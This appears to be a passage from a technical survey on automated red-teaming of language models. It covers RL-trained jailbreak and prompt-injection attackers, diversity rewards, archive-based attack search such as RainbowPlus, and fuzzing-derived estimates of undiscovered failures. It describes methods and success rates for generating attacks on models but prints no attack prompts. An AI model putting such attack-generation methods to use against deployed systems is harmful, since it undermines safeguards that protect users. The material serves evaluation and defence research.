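Tava tried to reproduce a finding from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which training raised an attacker's single-message success against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% while the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. The Microsoft team also trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with GRPO, but with a different reward. A judge graded how harmful and detailed the target's answer was instead of marking it pass or fail, and the attacker earned extra reward for tests that were coherent and stayed on task. The penalty for drifting from the original model was weighted at 0.1, compared with 0.005 in Tava's runs.

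Bullwinkel and colleagues partly make up for Tava's missing comparison. They studied diversity in attackers they trained against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed, so the narrowing does not require a changing target. However, they did not report the untrained attacker's spread in that study, so we cannot compare the sizes of the two losses. They also suspect that narrow attacks left gaps in the targets they co-trained. Their safest target failed on 4.7% of one standard benchmark, down from 18.8%, but still failed on 24.0% of an outside collection of jailbreaks, down from 39.3%.

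Neither study counts the weaknesses that a narrowed attacker stops finding. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) comes closer. It tests prompt injection against an agent in 949 scenarios and labels each successful test by which of 34 known techniques it used. Given the same amount of computing, Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84% of scenarios. AutoPI, which writes a test for every entry in a taxonomy and then reworks the failures, broke 43%, but its successes covered 31 techniques. In a longer run, Climbing the Hill's successes covered 21, and more than 99% of those successes used the same technique.

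The comparison somewhat favors AutoPI because the taxonomy that guides its search also scores the results. But Climbing the Hill has more successes, which raises its coverage. With 98 successes from each, AutoPI covers 22.9 techniques on average and Climbing the Hill covers 16.5.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a starker contrast from another system, ASPIRE. A search that only exploited earlier findings had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. The second search is much better for an evaluator who wants to know what can go wrong, because it found more than three times as many vulnerabilities with a success rate only 5.5 points lower.

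### Adding variety to the reward

Perhaps the most obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. The simplest way is to reward entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a set level. It applied only to the opening words of each test, where they expected the attacker to choose its approach. Average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they read the tests, they found that most of the added variety was in the phrasing and that the attacker still used few underlying approaches. With a maximum bonus weight of 0.15 instead of 0.10, entropy rose out of control and the attacker wrote incoherent text.

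Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a second method, which kept entropy stable without reducing attack success but left diversity unchanged. They conclude that the reward has to measure variety in strategy, because an attacker can too easily vary its wording without varying its strategy.

Novelty rewards encourage variety by comparing whole tests. The general form is success + λ × novelty, where novelty is a test's distance from some set of other tests and λ sets its weight. The effect depends on which tests are in that set. If the attacker's own tests are continually added, repeating an old idea earns less each time. With a fixed set, the novelty term only rewards distance from those tests, so an attacker could in principle move to one new approach and keep using it.

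In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) had an untrained Qwen3-8B write a fixed set of reference attacks, then rewarded the attacker during training for differing from them. In one configuration, adding this diversity reward made the attacker slightly worse on the goals it had trained on but better on new goals, and its successful attacks were more varied. When they added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. They could not explain the collapse and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. Each configuration had only one run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

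Their results also suggest that success and variety don't always trade off. The untrained model's successes were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, in line with Tava. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, possibly because every training prompt gave the attacker a specific goal and a suggested approach from a pool of about 36,000 combinations. Much of the variety therefore came from the instructions rather than from the attacker.

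### Keeping an archive

Quality-diversity search maintains variety by dividing the space of possible tests into a grid, for example by type of harm and style of attack, and keeping the best tests found for each cell. The search compares each test only with others in the same cell, so a very successful approach in one cell cannot displace a weaker one in another.

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, describe a version that works as follows:

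1. Fill the archive with starting prompts from an existing dataset.
2. Pick a stored prompt at random, and separately pick a cell at random.
3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt in several ways to fit that cell.
4. Discard rewrites that are too similar to the original.
5. Run the rest on the target, and have a judge estimate the probability that each response is unsafe.
6. Add every prompt that scores above a threshold to the cell, then return to step 2.

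In step 2, the program picks the cell at random, so past success doesn't affect how often it targets each cell. Past success still affects which prompts it rewrites, because cells with many stored prompts supply more of them.

An earlier system, Rainbow Teaming, kept only one prompt per cell, while RainbowPlus keeps them all. Against one target, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Success rates also rose sharply on all four targets, in one case from 54% to 87%. On the target with 10,400 prompts, the diversity score was about 0.84 for both systems. That score measures how few words the prompts share, and Dang and colleagues calculated it for a variant that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so it doesn't describe the full collection. The hundredfold increase in prompts is therefore weak evidence that RainbowPlus found many more kinds of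 failure.

People also have to specify the grid's dimensions by hand, which Dang and colleagues list as a limitation. A kind of failure that fits none of the cells can turn up only by accident, and the archive would not show that it was missing. RainbowPlus also files each prompt under the cell that the rewriting model was asked to target, whether or not the prompt fits it. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by labeling the finished tests, since a model asked for one technique may well use another.

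### Making old successes stop paying

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, change the target rather than the attacker's reward. They train the attacker for a while and save every prompt that works. They then fine-tune the target to refuse all the saved prompts, reset the attacker to its original state, clear its memory of recent attempts, and start again. Old approaches now get little reward, so the attacker has to find others. Rounds after the fifth added little variety. Finally, they train one attacker on the prompts from all the rounds.

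They combined this with a GFlowNet, a type of model trained to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones. This should favor variety, and Yun and colleagues found that it helped, but the GFlowNet alone still clustered around successes that were easy to find.

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a target to resist prompts from the plain GFlowNet and another to resist prompts from Active Attacks. They then tried each attacker's prompts on the copy hardened against the other. Prompts from Active Attacks worked 31.28% of the time, and those from the plain GFlowNet worked 0.07% of the time. So Active Attacks had found nearly everything the plain version found, plus much that it missed. They describe the gain as more than 400-fold, but the two percentages are more informative because the ratio's denominator is close to zero. The extra fine-tuning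 added about 6% to a training time of 22 and a half hours.

The targets in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the target, which outside evaluators of a commercial model often lack. Prompts from later rounds worked on a hardened copy, so an evaluator would need to rerun them on the original model before reporting them as failures of that model. The hardened copies serve mainly to redirect the search, whereas training a released model on past findings can make its later scores misleading.

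Tava, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, also retrained their targets during co-training, but their attackers still narrowed. In Tava's case, this may be because retraining the target never stopped the attacker's methods from working. The median success rate against the current, retrained target rose from 4% over the first three attacker updates to 40% over the last three. Tava used at most 64 successful attacks in each target update, whereas Yun and colleagues trained on everything collected so far. Yun and colleagues also restarted the attacker each time, while Tava's attacker retained its earlier training. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear how much the restart matters.

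### Distance between texts and distance between failures

Most of these results depend on embedding distance, which measures how different two texts are, but an evaluator needs to know whether the target fails on them for different reasons. Prompts about unrelated subjects can exploit the same weakness, and a small change in wording can be enough to exploit a different one.

ADR reduces the problem by comparing only tests written for the same request, which keeps the subject roughly constant. But quite different attackers can have similar ADRs. Tava used an automatic method to sort the successful training tests into seven families. At the end of Run 1, one family accounted for 79% of successes. In Run 3, the largest family accounted for 32%, and three others accounted for 17% to 30% each. An evaluator would presumably prefer the attacker from Run 3, but ADR, the headline measure, was nearly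 the same for both, at 0.64 in Run 1 and 0.62 in Run 3.

Yun and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. Earlier methods, including one with a novelty reward based on embeddings, scored fairly well on cosine distance even though most of their prompts fell into a few categories of harm. The researchers propose a categorical distance, which is 0 if a classifier puts two prompts in the same category and 1 if it does not. Its average is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. Rewording a prompt can't raise this average unless it changes the prompt's category, but the measure ignores variety within a category and can't account for categories missing from the classifier's list.

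The measures can also rank attackers differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that AutoPI was ahead of every rival when they counted techniques, but when they used embedding distance over all scenarios, one rival matched it with one embedding model and beat it with another. Both rankings may be valid because they measure different things, but calling an attacker "diverse" means little without saying which measure was used.

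Li and colleagues count a failure as new if fixing the earlier ones would not address it, a criterion that doesn't require comparing texts. The cross-test by Yun and colleagues comes close to applying it by fine-tuning the target on one set of findings and then measuring how much of the other set still works. The result depends on how broad the fix is. If fine-tuning made the target refuse almost everything, almost every failure in the other set would look like an old one. Yun and colleagues checked that the hardened model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not test whether it still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

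## What software fuzzing shows about undiscovered failures

Software testers also use automated searches that learn from their own results, and they have spent years studying how to estimate what these searches miss. Their main tool is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them random or malformed, to see which make it crash. Bamohabbat Chafjiri (2026) traces the method to 1989, when Barton Miller and colleagues built a random testing tool for Unix utilities. Google's OSS-Fuzz service now covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service has helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs.

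### Blackbox and greybox fuzzing

A blackbox fuzzer tests a program without observing its internal workings. In its simplest form, it randomly changes ("mutates") sample inputs, known as seeds, and runs the program on the results, without using the outcome of one test to choose the next.

A greybox, or coverage-guided, fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. This record is the input's coverage, and the fuzzer uses it in a loop:

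1. Pick a seed from a queue.
2. Mutate it at random.
3. Run the program on the result and record the coverage.
4. If the input ran code that no earlier input had run, add it to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise, discard it.

Step 4 can make a large difference. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes, and that it checks those bytes one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a blackbox fuzzer that fills in all four at random has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of triggering the crash on each test, or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

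A greybox fuzzer can change one byte at a time instead. When it gets the first byte right, the program moves on to the second check. That check is code that hasn't run before, so the fuzzer saves the input as a seed and works from it. Each step requires picking the right one of four bytes and the right one of 256 values, which takes 1,024 tests on average. If the fuzzer always works from its newest seed, it reaches the crash after about 4,100 tests.

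Greybox fuzzing is a form of adaptive test prioritization. Unlike the attackers that Tava trained, a greybox fuzzer is not rewarded for repeating a success, so its design favors searching elsewhere.

### Choosing which seed to mutate

The queue can grow to tens of thousands of seeds, so the fuzzer needs a rule for step 1, which researchers call seed scheduling. Exploitation means working on a seed that recently led to new code, and exploration means trying a neglected one.

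*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) presents T-Scheduler, which was built for the widely used fuzzer AFL++ and treats the choice of what to test next as a bandit problem. T-Scheduler keeps two numbers for each feature of the code, typically a jump from one block of instructions to another. For feature k, α_k is one plus the number of tests that ran the feature and found something new, and β_k is one plus the number that ran it and found nothing new. Thompson sampling would draw a value θ_k from Beta(α_k, β_k) for every feature and pick the feature with the highest value.

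Luo and colleagues found that this rule tends to select the same few inputs repeatedly. They therefore draw a second value, ψ_k, from Beta(α_k + β_k, α_k²), and pick the feature with the highest product ψ_k θ_k. The fuzzer then mutates the best seed it has stored for that feature, with a preference for small and fast ones. The average value of ψ_k is

(α_k + β_k) / (α_k² + α_k + β_k)

which is close to 1/α_k for a feature with many successes and few failures, and close to 1 when failures vastly outnumber successes. Three invented features show the effect:

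| Feature | α | β | Average θ | Average ψ | Average product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old favorite | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Recently found | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Dead end | 2 | 198 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Ordinary Thompson sampling would nearly always choose the old favorite. With the correction, the recently found feature's average score is about seven times the old favorite's. The dead end still ranks last because its low θ outweighs its high ψ. The formula mainly penalizes past success, although Luo and colleagues describe ψ as a penalty on frequently covered code. The dead end, for example, receives almost no penalty despite having run about 200 times.

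The correction's measured benefit was small. In ten 72-hour trials on a set of programs with known bugs, T-Scheduler found 65 distinct bugs with the correction and 62 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. On 19 other programs, the version without the correction reached or tied for the highest coverage on 13, and the corrected version did so on 5. The two tests used different programs and recorded coverage differently, so they don't show that finding the extra bugs reduced coverage. One of AFL++'s existing schedules, which uses a fixed heuristic instead of a bandit, also found 65 bugs and reached or tied for the highest coverage on 16 of the 19 programs.

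### Testing as species discovery

Even with a good scheduler, the tester has to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) approaches this question through ecology. A biologist surveying insects in a rain forest catches a limited number, identifies their species and estimates how much the survey has missed. In Böhme's analogy, each test input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a type of crash or a path through the code.

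The framework defines the discovery probability as the chance that the next test reveals any species not seen before, and residual risk as the chance that it reveals a failure not yet found. If failures are the only species, the two are equal.

Testers can estimate the discovery probability with a formula named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose history The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to work on the German Enigma cipher machine. After n tests, let f₁ be the number of species seen exactly once, which ecologists call singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is

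f₁ / n

We can learn about unseen species from the ones already seen. Each of the n tests can be compared with the other n − 1, as if it had been run last. It would then have been a discovery if its species appears in none of the others, which makes that species a singleton. This is true of f₁ tests, so f₁/n estimates the chance that one more test will discover a new species.

The algebra gives the same answer. If species i turns up with probability p_i on each test, it is a singleton after n tests with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Summing over all species and dividing by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). This is the expected discovery probability after n − 1 tests, so on average f₁/n only slightly overestimates the discovery probability after n tests.

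Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees five failure types exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 5/1,000, or a 0.5% chance that the next test reveals a new type. This estimate doesn't depend on how many other types the evaluator has seen more than once.

The estimate does not measure how many types remain or how harmful they are. Fifty unseen types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each would add up to 0.5%, and so would 5,000 types with a probability of 1 in a million each. The estimate also applies only to the next test from the same source, so a fuzzer that never generates a certain kind of file can have a discovery probability near zero even if the program fails on every such file.

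When a fuzzing campaign has found no failures, testers count pieces of code as species instead of failure types, because a fuzzer that still reaches new code may also reach new bugs. In Böhme's framework, a new bug also counts as a new species, so the discovery probability can't be lower than the residual risk. The tester can therefore justify stopping if the discovery probability is tiny.

### How feedback hides what is left

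Good–Turing estimation assumes that every test comes from the same fixed distribution. A blackbox fuzzer that mutates the same seeds in the same way meets this assumption, but a greybox fuzzer violates the assumption whenever it adds a seed. Adaptive bias is the error that results when earlier findings change how later tests are drawn.

Böhme knew about this problem in 2018 but thought it manageable. He ran AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias despite the feedback. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that blackbox estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk in a greybox campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls below an acceptable level, the campaign may need to be orders of magnitude longer for the actual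 risk to reach that level.

The main reason, in their analysis, is that the probability of finding a specific error increases during the campaign. In the four-byte example, no single-byte change can cause the crash at the start, so the probability of a crash on the next test is zero. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, the probability is 1 in 1,024, even though the program has not changed.

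The same example shows how feedback removes the evidence that Good–Turing relies on. When the fuzzer finds the third correct byte, the code it unlocks is a singleton. But the fuzzer immediately begins mutating the new seed, and about one in four mutations leaves the three correct bytes unchanged and runs that code again. The code therefore stops being a singleton after about four tests, and f₁ stays at zero for roughly the next thousand. As a result, the Good–Turing estimate is zero for almost the entire campaign, although every test has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching new code.

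An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by following up each new failure with similar tests. The follow-ups produce more examples of failure types that had been seen only once, so f₁ drops even if many types remain undiscovered.

Böhme and colleagues introduced two kinds of estimator to deal with adaptive bias. Both use the fact that the test distribution changes only when the fuzzer adds a seed, so the tests between two additions form a short blackbox campaign.

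The Reset estimator counts singletons only among recent tests, starting from the most recent additions to the queue. This discards old tests that came from a different distribution. But in the version that Lee and Böhme later tested, the formula still divides this recent count by the number of tests in the whole campaign, which lowers the estimate.

The Mean Local estimator keeps separate records for each seed. It estimates the chance that mutating a given seed will reach new code, then averages these local estimates according to how often the fuzzer picks each seed. For seed t, let q_t be the probability that the fuzzer picks it, n_t the number of times it has done so, and f₁,t the number of singletons in those tests. The estimate is the sum of q_t times a local value:

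- f₁,t / n_t if the seed's tests include singletons
- 1 / (n_t + 2) if they include none
- 1 if the fuzzer has not yet used the seed

Suppose the queue holds three seeds. The fuzzer picks the first half of the time, and its 1,000 tests include two singletons, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. The fuzzer picks the second 30% of the time, and its 98 tests have produced no singletons, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The third is untested and has a 20% chance of being picked, so it contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The total is 0.204, and nearly all of it comes from the untested seed. Giving untested seeds this much weight protects against stopping too early but can make the estimate far too high.

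### When one discovery counts a thousand times

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Good–Turing usually overstates the chance of a discovery, so testers who rely on it test for too long. This seems to contradict the 2021 finding.

The difference starts with what the formula counts. An insect belongs to one species, but a single test can run thousands of pieces of code. With code as the species, f₁/n no longer estimates the chance that the next test finds something new. It estimates the coverage rate, which is the expected number of new pieces of code per test. That gives a chain of three quantities:

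residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The coverage rate can be much larger than the discovery probability because pieces of code depend on one another. If a program has a rarely used branch with 1,000 consecutive steps, the first test to enter it discovers all of them at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, 99 tests leave four singletons, for an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth test enters a long branch and raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

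They correct this by counting tests instead of pieces of code. The new estimate is the share of tests that contain at least one singleton. In the example, three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 0.03. The idea comes from statisticians studying Chinese poetry, where many characters tend to appear together in the same line.

Lee and Böhme tested the correction on eight programs with AFL++'s feedback switched off. They measured the true discovery probability at each point by running as many additional tests as they had already run and counting how many reached new code. The corrected estimator's median error was about one-fifth of Good–Turing's.

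The effect on stopping times was sometimes large. For the database program SQLite, the measured discovery probability first fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good–Turing after almost six hours. The measured probability reached 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours, but Good–Turing did not reach it in any of 20 day-long runs. The correction helped less for the network library Libpcap, where the measured probability reached the chosen threshold in under two minutes, but the corrected estimate took more than nine hours and Good–Turing about thirteen.

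Even an accurate discovery probability can be a poor estimate of residual risk, because most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with bugs that blackbox fuzzing could find within a day, Good–Turing overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600, and the corrected estimator overstated it by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. Both estimates are valid upper limits, but a tester who waits for either to become very small will do a lot of unnecessary testing.

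### Why both findings can be right

The findings from 2021 and 2025 describe two opposite errors. Feedback makes an estimate too low because the fuzzer revisits its singletons and moves closer to undiscovered code. Dependence makes it too high because one rare test can produce hundreds of singletons. A greybox campaign has both errors, which don't necessarily cancel out, while a blackbox campaign has only the error from dependence.

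Lee and Böhme also ran greybox campaigns on the same eight programs, with the following results:

| Campaign | Estimator | Usual direction of error | Likely consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackbox | Good–Turing on code coverage | Too high | Testing continues too long |
| Blackbox | Corrected for dependence | Much closer | Stopping time usually about right |
| Greybox | Reset | Too low, by a factor of about 2,600 on average | Testing stops far too early |
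| Greybox | Mean Local | Too high, by a factor of about 70 on average | Testing continues too long |
| Greybox | Mean Local, corrected for dependence | Too high, by a factor of about 33 on average | Testing continues too long |

The averages in the table use a logarithmic scale, which strongly affects how the estimators compare. Ordinary relative error favors low estimates because their error can never exceed 1, while the error of high estimates has no limit. By that measure, Reset ranks best on all eight programs, with a relative error of about 0.92, compared with 1.35 to more than 7,000 for the corrected Mean Local estimator. Always estimating zero risk would give a relative error of 1, which would also beat the corrected Mean Local estimator on every program.

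So the dependence correction improves greybox estimates but still leaves them inaccurate. The best result was for SQLite, where the corrected Mean Local estimate was too high by a factor of a little over two. For the compression library Zlib, it was too high by a factor of about 600, and the correction made almost no difference. Lee and Böhme attribute many of the worst cases to newly added seeds that the fuzzer has not yet used, as in the example with three seeds. A tester would usually prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, since unnecessary tests do less harm than a missed vulnerability.

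### Coverage that only seems to level off

Testers often use a simpler stopping rule and end a campaign when the coverage curve goes flat. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe a version with an explicit threshold, such as fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes, and try to predict when a campaign will reach it. This kind of rule helps testers judge whether further testing is worthwhile, but reaching the threshold doesn't show that the fuzzer has covered everything it could, which is the stronger sense of saturation.

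Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, looked for saturation in week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. They could identify a maximum coverage for only one program. For most others, coverage kept growing linearly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same amount.

This kind of growth is easy to mistake for a plateau. If a fuzzer covers 100 new branches with every tenfold increase in time, it covers 100 between hour 10 and hour 100, but only about seven on the last day of a week-long campaign. The curve looks nearly flat by then on a linear time axis, but a campaign ten times as long would cover another 100 branches.

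Studies of OSS-Fuzz give mixed evidence on whether coverage keeps growing. When Liyanage and colleagues checked 138 of its projects in 2022, 72% had covered no more functions than five months earlier. Shirai and colleagues analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, each with at least a year of coverage data, and found that coverage generally kept increasing. Slow growth could explain both results, since five months is short compared with a campaign that has run for years. The projects' code was also changing, which makes rising coverage harder to interpret. Shirai and colleagues also found that many bugs turned up soon after a project joined OSS-Fuzz, and that later bugs were more likely to appear when coverage had changed, whether up or down.

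### Can testers estimate the maximum?

If testers knew how much code a fuzzer could ever reach, they could tell how close it was to finishing. Ecologists face an equivalent problem when they estimate the total number of species in a forest. When the number of tests is large, Chao2, one of their best-known formulas, estimates the number of unseen species as about f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. For a fuzzer that has seen 40 pieces of code once and 20 twice, the estimate is 1,600/40, or 40 pieces of code still unseen.

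Estimating the total number of species is harder than estimating the probability of discovering a new one. A small chance of finding something new is compatible with almost any number of extremely rare species, so the statistician Anne Chao proposed her original formula only as a lower bound. In their 2023 study, Liyanage and colleagues tried seven estimators and found that all of them predicted "false peaks" on large programs, meaning maximums that the fuzzers then exceeded.

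Three later studies examine whether these estimates can become reliable. Two are registered reports, in which researchers publish their plans before they have results. In one of these, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (July 2025), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues propose to test 12 estimators on artificial programs generated from formal grammars, so that they would know exactly which code a fuzzer can reach. They would also group the data from 32 real programs into time blocks of different lengths, such as 5, 15 or 60 minutes. Block length should have little effect on the estimates, so an estimator that gives conflicting results for the same campaign at different block lengths is unreliable, even if nobody knows the true maximum.

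In a plan from February 2026, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) intend to test a proposed signal for when to trust an estimate. The claim is that adaptive bias becomes small once the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. They would run AFL++ with and without feedback and check whether the two estimates agree at that point. Neither plan reports results, so neither is evidence yet that the estimators work or fail.

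That signal calls for caution because the supporting proof assumes that all species are equally likely. With 1,000 such species, f₁ and f₂ become equal after about 2,000 tests, when about 271 species have appeared once, another 271 twice and 135 not at all. The number seen once is then a safe upper limit on the number unseen. But suppose the program also has 10,000 species that each appear once in a billion tests. The first 2,000 tests would almost certainly miss all of them, so f₁ and f₂ would still match at about 271, with more than 10,000 species unseen. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are possible, and they aim in part to find out whether they are rare in practice.

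The third study, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), does report results. It fitted six statistical distributions to coverage data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated reachable coverage no more accurately than existing formulas did. A distribution that closely fits the species testers have seen can therefore still give wrong estimates of the unseen ones.

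They also report that existing estimators often overstate reachable coverage, whereas the 2023 study found that they understate it. The two studies used different sets of programs, which may explain the difference. Either way, testers can't correct the estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### What carries over to AI models

The Good–Turing formula needs no access to code, so an evaluator can apply it to failure types in a language model, as in the example with 1,000 tests, if the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A random sample of real conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used to predict failure rates, comes close to meeting this condition. Tests from an adaptive system such as CART do not, because the system returns to categories where it has found failures. The fuzzing results suggest that f₁/n from such a search would probably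 be too low.

Coverage is much harder to carry over to AI evaluation, and evaluators have no agreed equivalent. A fuzzer can record which code each input runs, and different inputs run different code. A language model performs much the same sequence of calculations for every prompt, so recording those calculations reveals little about which behaviors a test has exercised.

Coverage data matters most when a search finds no failures. Even if a fuzzer has never caused a crash, it can still show that one test in a million is reaching new code, which gives the tester an upper estimate of the remaining risk. An AI evaluator with 1,000 passes has no comparable measure of how often tests reach something new. Evaluators can use other methods that don't need a coverage map, such as capture–recapture and bounds on unseen probability, but these rely on their own assumptions.

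Evaluators could instead count risk categories, attack techniques or clusters of similar prompts, but the estimate would then depend on how finely they divide them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tests end in failure. If evaluators treat every failing prompt as its own type, there are 40 singletons and the estimate is 4%. If they sort the failures by cause and five causes appear only once, the estimate is 0.5%. If they use three broad harm categories and each appears several times, the estimate is zero. Programmers also choose between counting lines, branches and functions, but a program's structure defines those units, while people have to invent categories for a model's behavior.

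Even in software, coverage is an imperfect guide to failures. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reaching a bug, which means running the faulty line, and triggering it, which also requires data that make the line fail. A search can cover all the code and still miss bugs that only an unusual value triggers. Similarly, an AI evaluator can test every category on a list and still miss failures, because a harmless answer to one question about a subject doesn't rule out a harmful answer to another.

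Grading errors are also more damaging in AI testing than in fuzzing. A crash is usually easy to recognize, but a judge model may mark a safe answer as a failure. If it does so once in every 200 tests, 1,000 tests produce about five false failures. Each may look like a new type that appeared only once. If all five do, the formula gives an estimate of 0.5% even for a model with no failures. Evaluators should therefore check the singletons by hand before using the formula.

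The number of tests also limits what the formula can show. Lee and Böhme used stopping thresholds from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100 million, which is feasible because fuzzers can run thousands of tests per second. With 1,000 tests of an AI model, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 in 1,000, and an estimate of zero means only that no failure type appeared exactly once.

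## Why active learning misses regions, and what reweighting can repair

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they decide which examples to label. To train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, they need examples with known answers. Raw inputs are often easy to collect, but labeling them takes a lot of work because someone has to read each text or run an experiment. In active learning, a program uses the labels it already has to choose which examples people should label next. Active testing applies the same idea to evaluating a finished model.

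Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a program needs. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of points on a line, where every point left of some threshold is negative and every point right of it is positive. A program can get the label of the middle point, rule out half of the line, and repeat. It finds the threshold with about 20 labels where ordinary training would need a million. The program saves labels by inferring most answers instead of checking them, so a wrong inference can go unnoticed.

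### The missed cluster

A common form of active learning labels a few randomly chosen points and fits a classifier to them. It then repeatedly requests a label for the unlabeled point closest to the classifier's boundary and refits. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows how this can fail even with unlimited labels.

In the example, the points lie on a line in four groups. The classifier can only choose one threshold and label every point to the right of it positive. The table compares the threshold the classifier settles on with the best one.

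| Group | Share of points | True label | Error at the learned threshold | Error at the best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Inner left | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| Inner right | 5% | Half negative, half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| Far right | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The two outer groups contain 90% of the points, so a small random sample may include no others. Ten random labels have about a 60% chance of missing the inner-left group. The first threshold then falls in the inner-right group, which lies near the center of the line. The closest unlabeled point is always in that group too, so each new label helps locate the change from negative to positive there, but none comes from the inner-left group. The classifier's error therefore stays at 5%, while a threshold to the left of both inner groups would halve it.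 Random labeling would reach the inner-left group about once in every 20 labels.

If "positive" means that the target model fails, the inner-left group is a small failure region in an area that the test policy treats as safe. A bandit rule tests such an area rarely because its estimated failure rate is low. The policy in this example chooses tests by uncertainty rather than by expected failures, and it still misses the region.

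Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the program tracks every threshold still plausible given the labels so far, and requests a label for a point whenever those thresholds disagree about it. If all the labels come from the outer groups, any threshold between those groups is still plausible. Some of these thresholds classify the inner-left group as positive and others as negative, so the program requests a label from that group.

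Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy, which first sorts the unlabeled points into clusters. The program labels random points within each cluster and moves on only when enough of them agree. If one of two equally large clusters has 5% minority labels and the other has 50%, their adaptive rule sends about ten times as many queries to the second. But random sampling works better when a finer division could separate the labels in the first cluster and none could in the second.

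### Confident errors

Many classifiers output a probability for each answer, and uncertainty sampling requests labels for the inputs where those probabilities are least decisive. A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.08 bits at 99%.

Suppose a classifier assigns a 99% probability of "harmless" to a whole family of harmful requests. These requests have low entropy, so they get low priority, just as they would if the classifier were right. A policy that picked inputs for labeling in proportion to entropy would pick each of these requests about one-twelfth as often as a request rated at 50%. A policy that always picked the highest-entropy input would reach them only after labeling every input the classifier was less certain about.

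van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, uncertainty sampling produced much worse classifiers than random sampling did. A method that gave every example some chance of selection did about as well as random sampling. They suggest that uncertainty sampling may have completely disregarded some parts of the data.

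### Weighting results by their chance of selection

An evaluator who wants a failure rate, rather than a trained classifier, can correct for uneven selection if they know how uneven it was. Take a pool of N inputs, and let L_i be 1 if the target model fails on input i and 0 if it passes. The test policy draws input i with probability q_i, and the evaluator divides the result by N q_i. The expected value is then

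Σ q_i × L_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ L_i

which is the pool's failure rate. The selection probabilities cancel because an input that the policy picks ten times as often as random selection would also counts one-tenth as much. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting or importance weighting.

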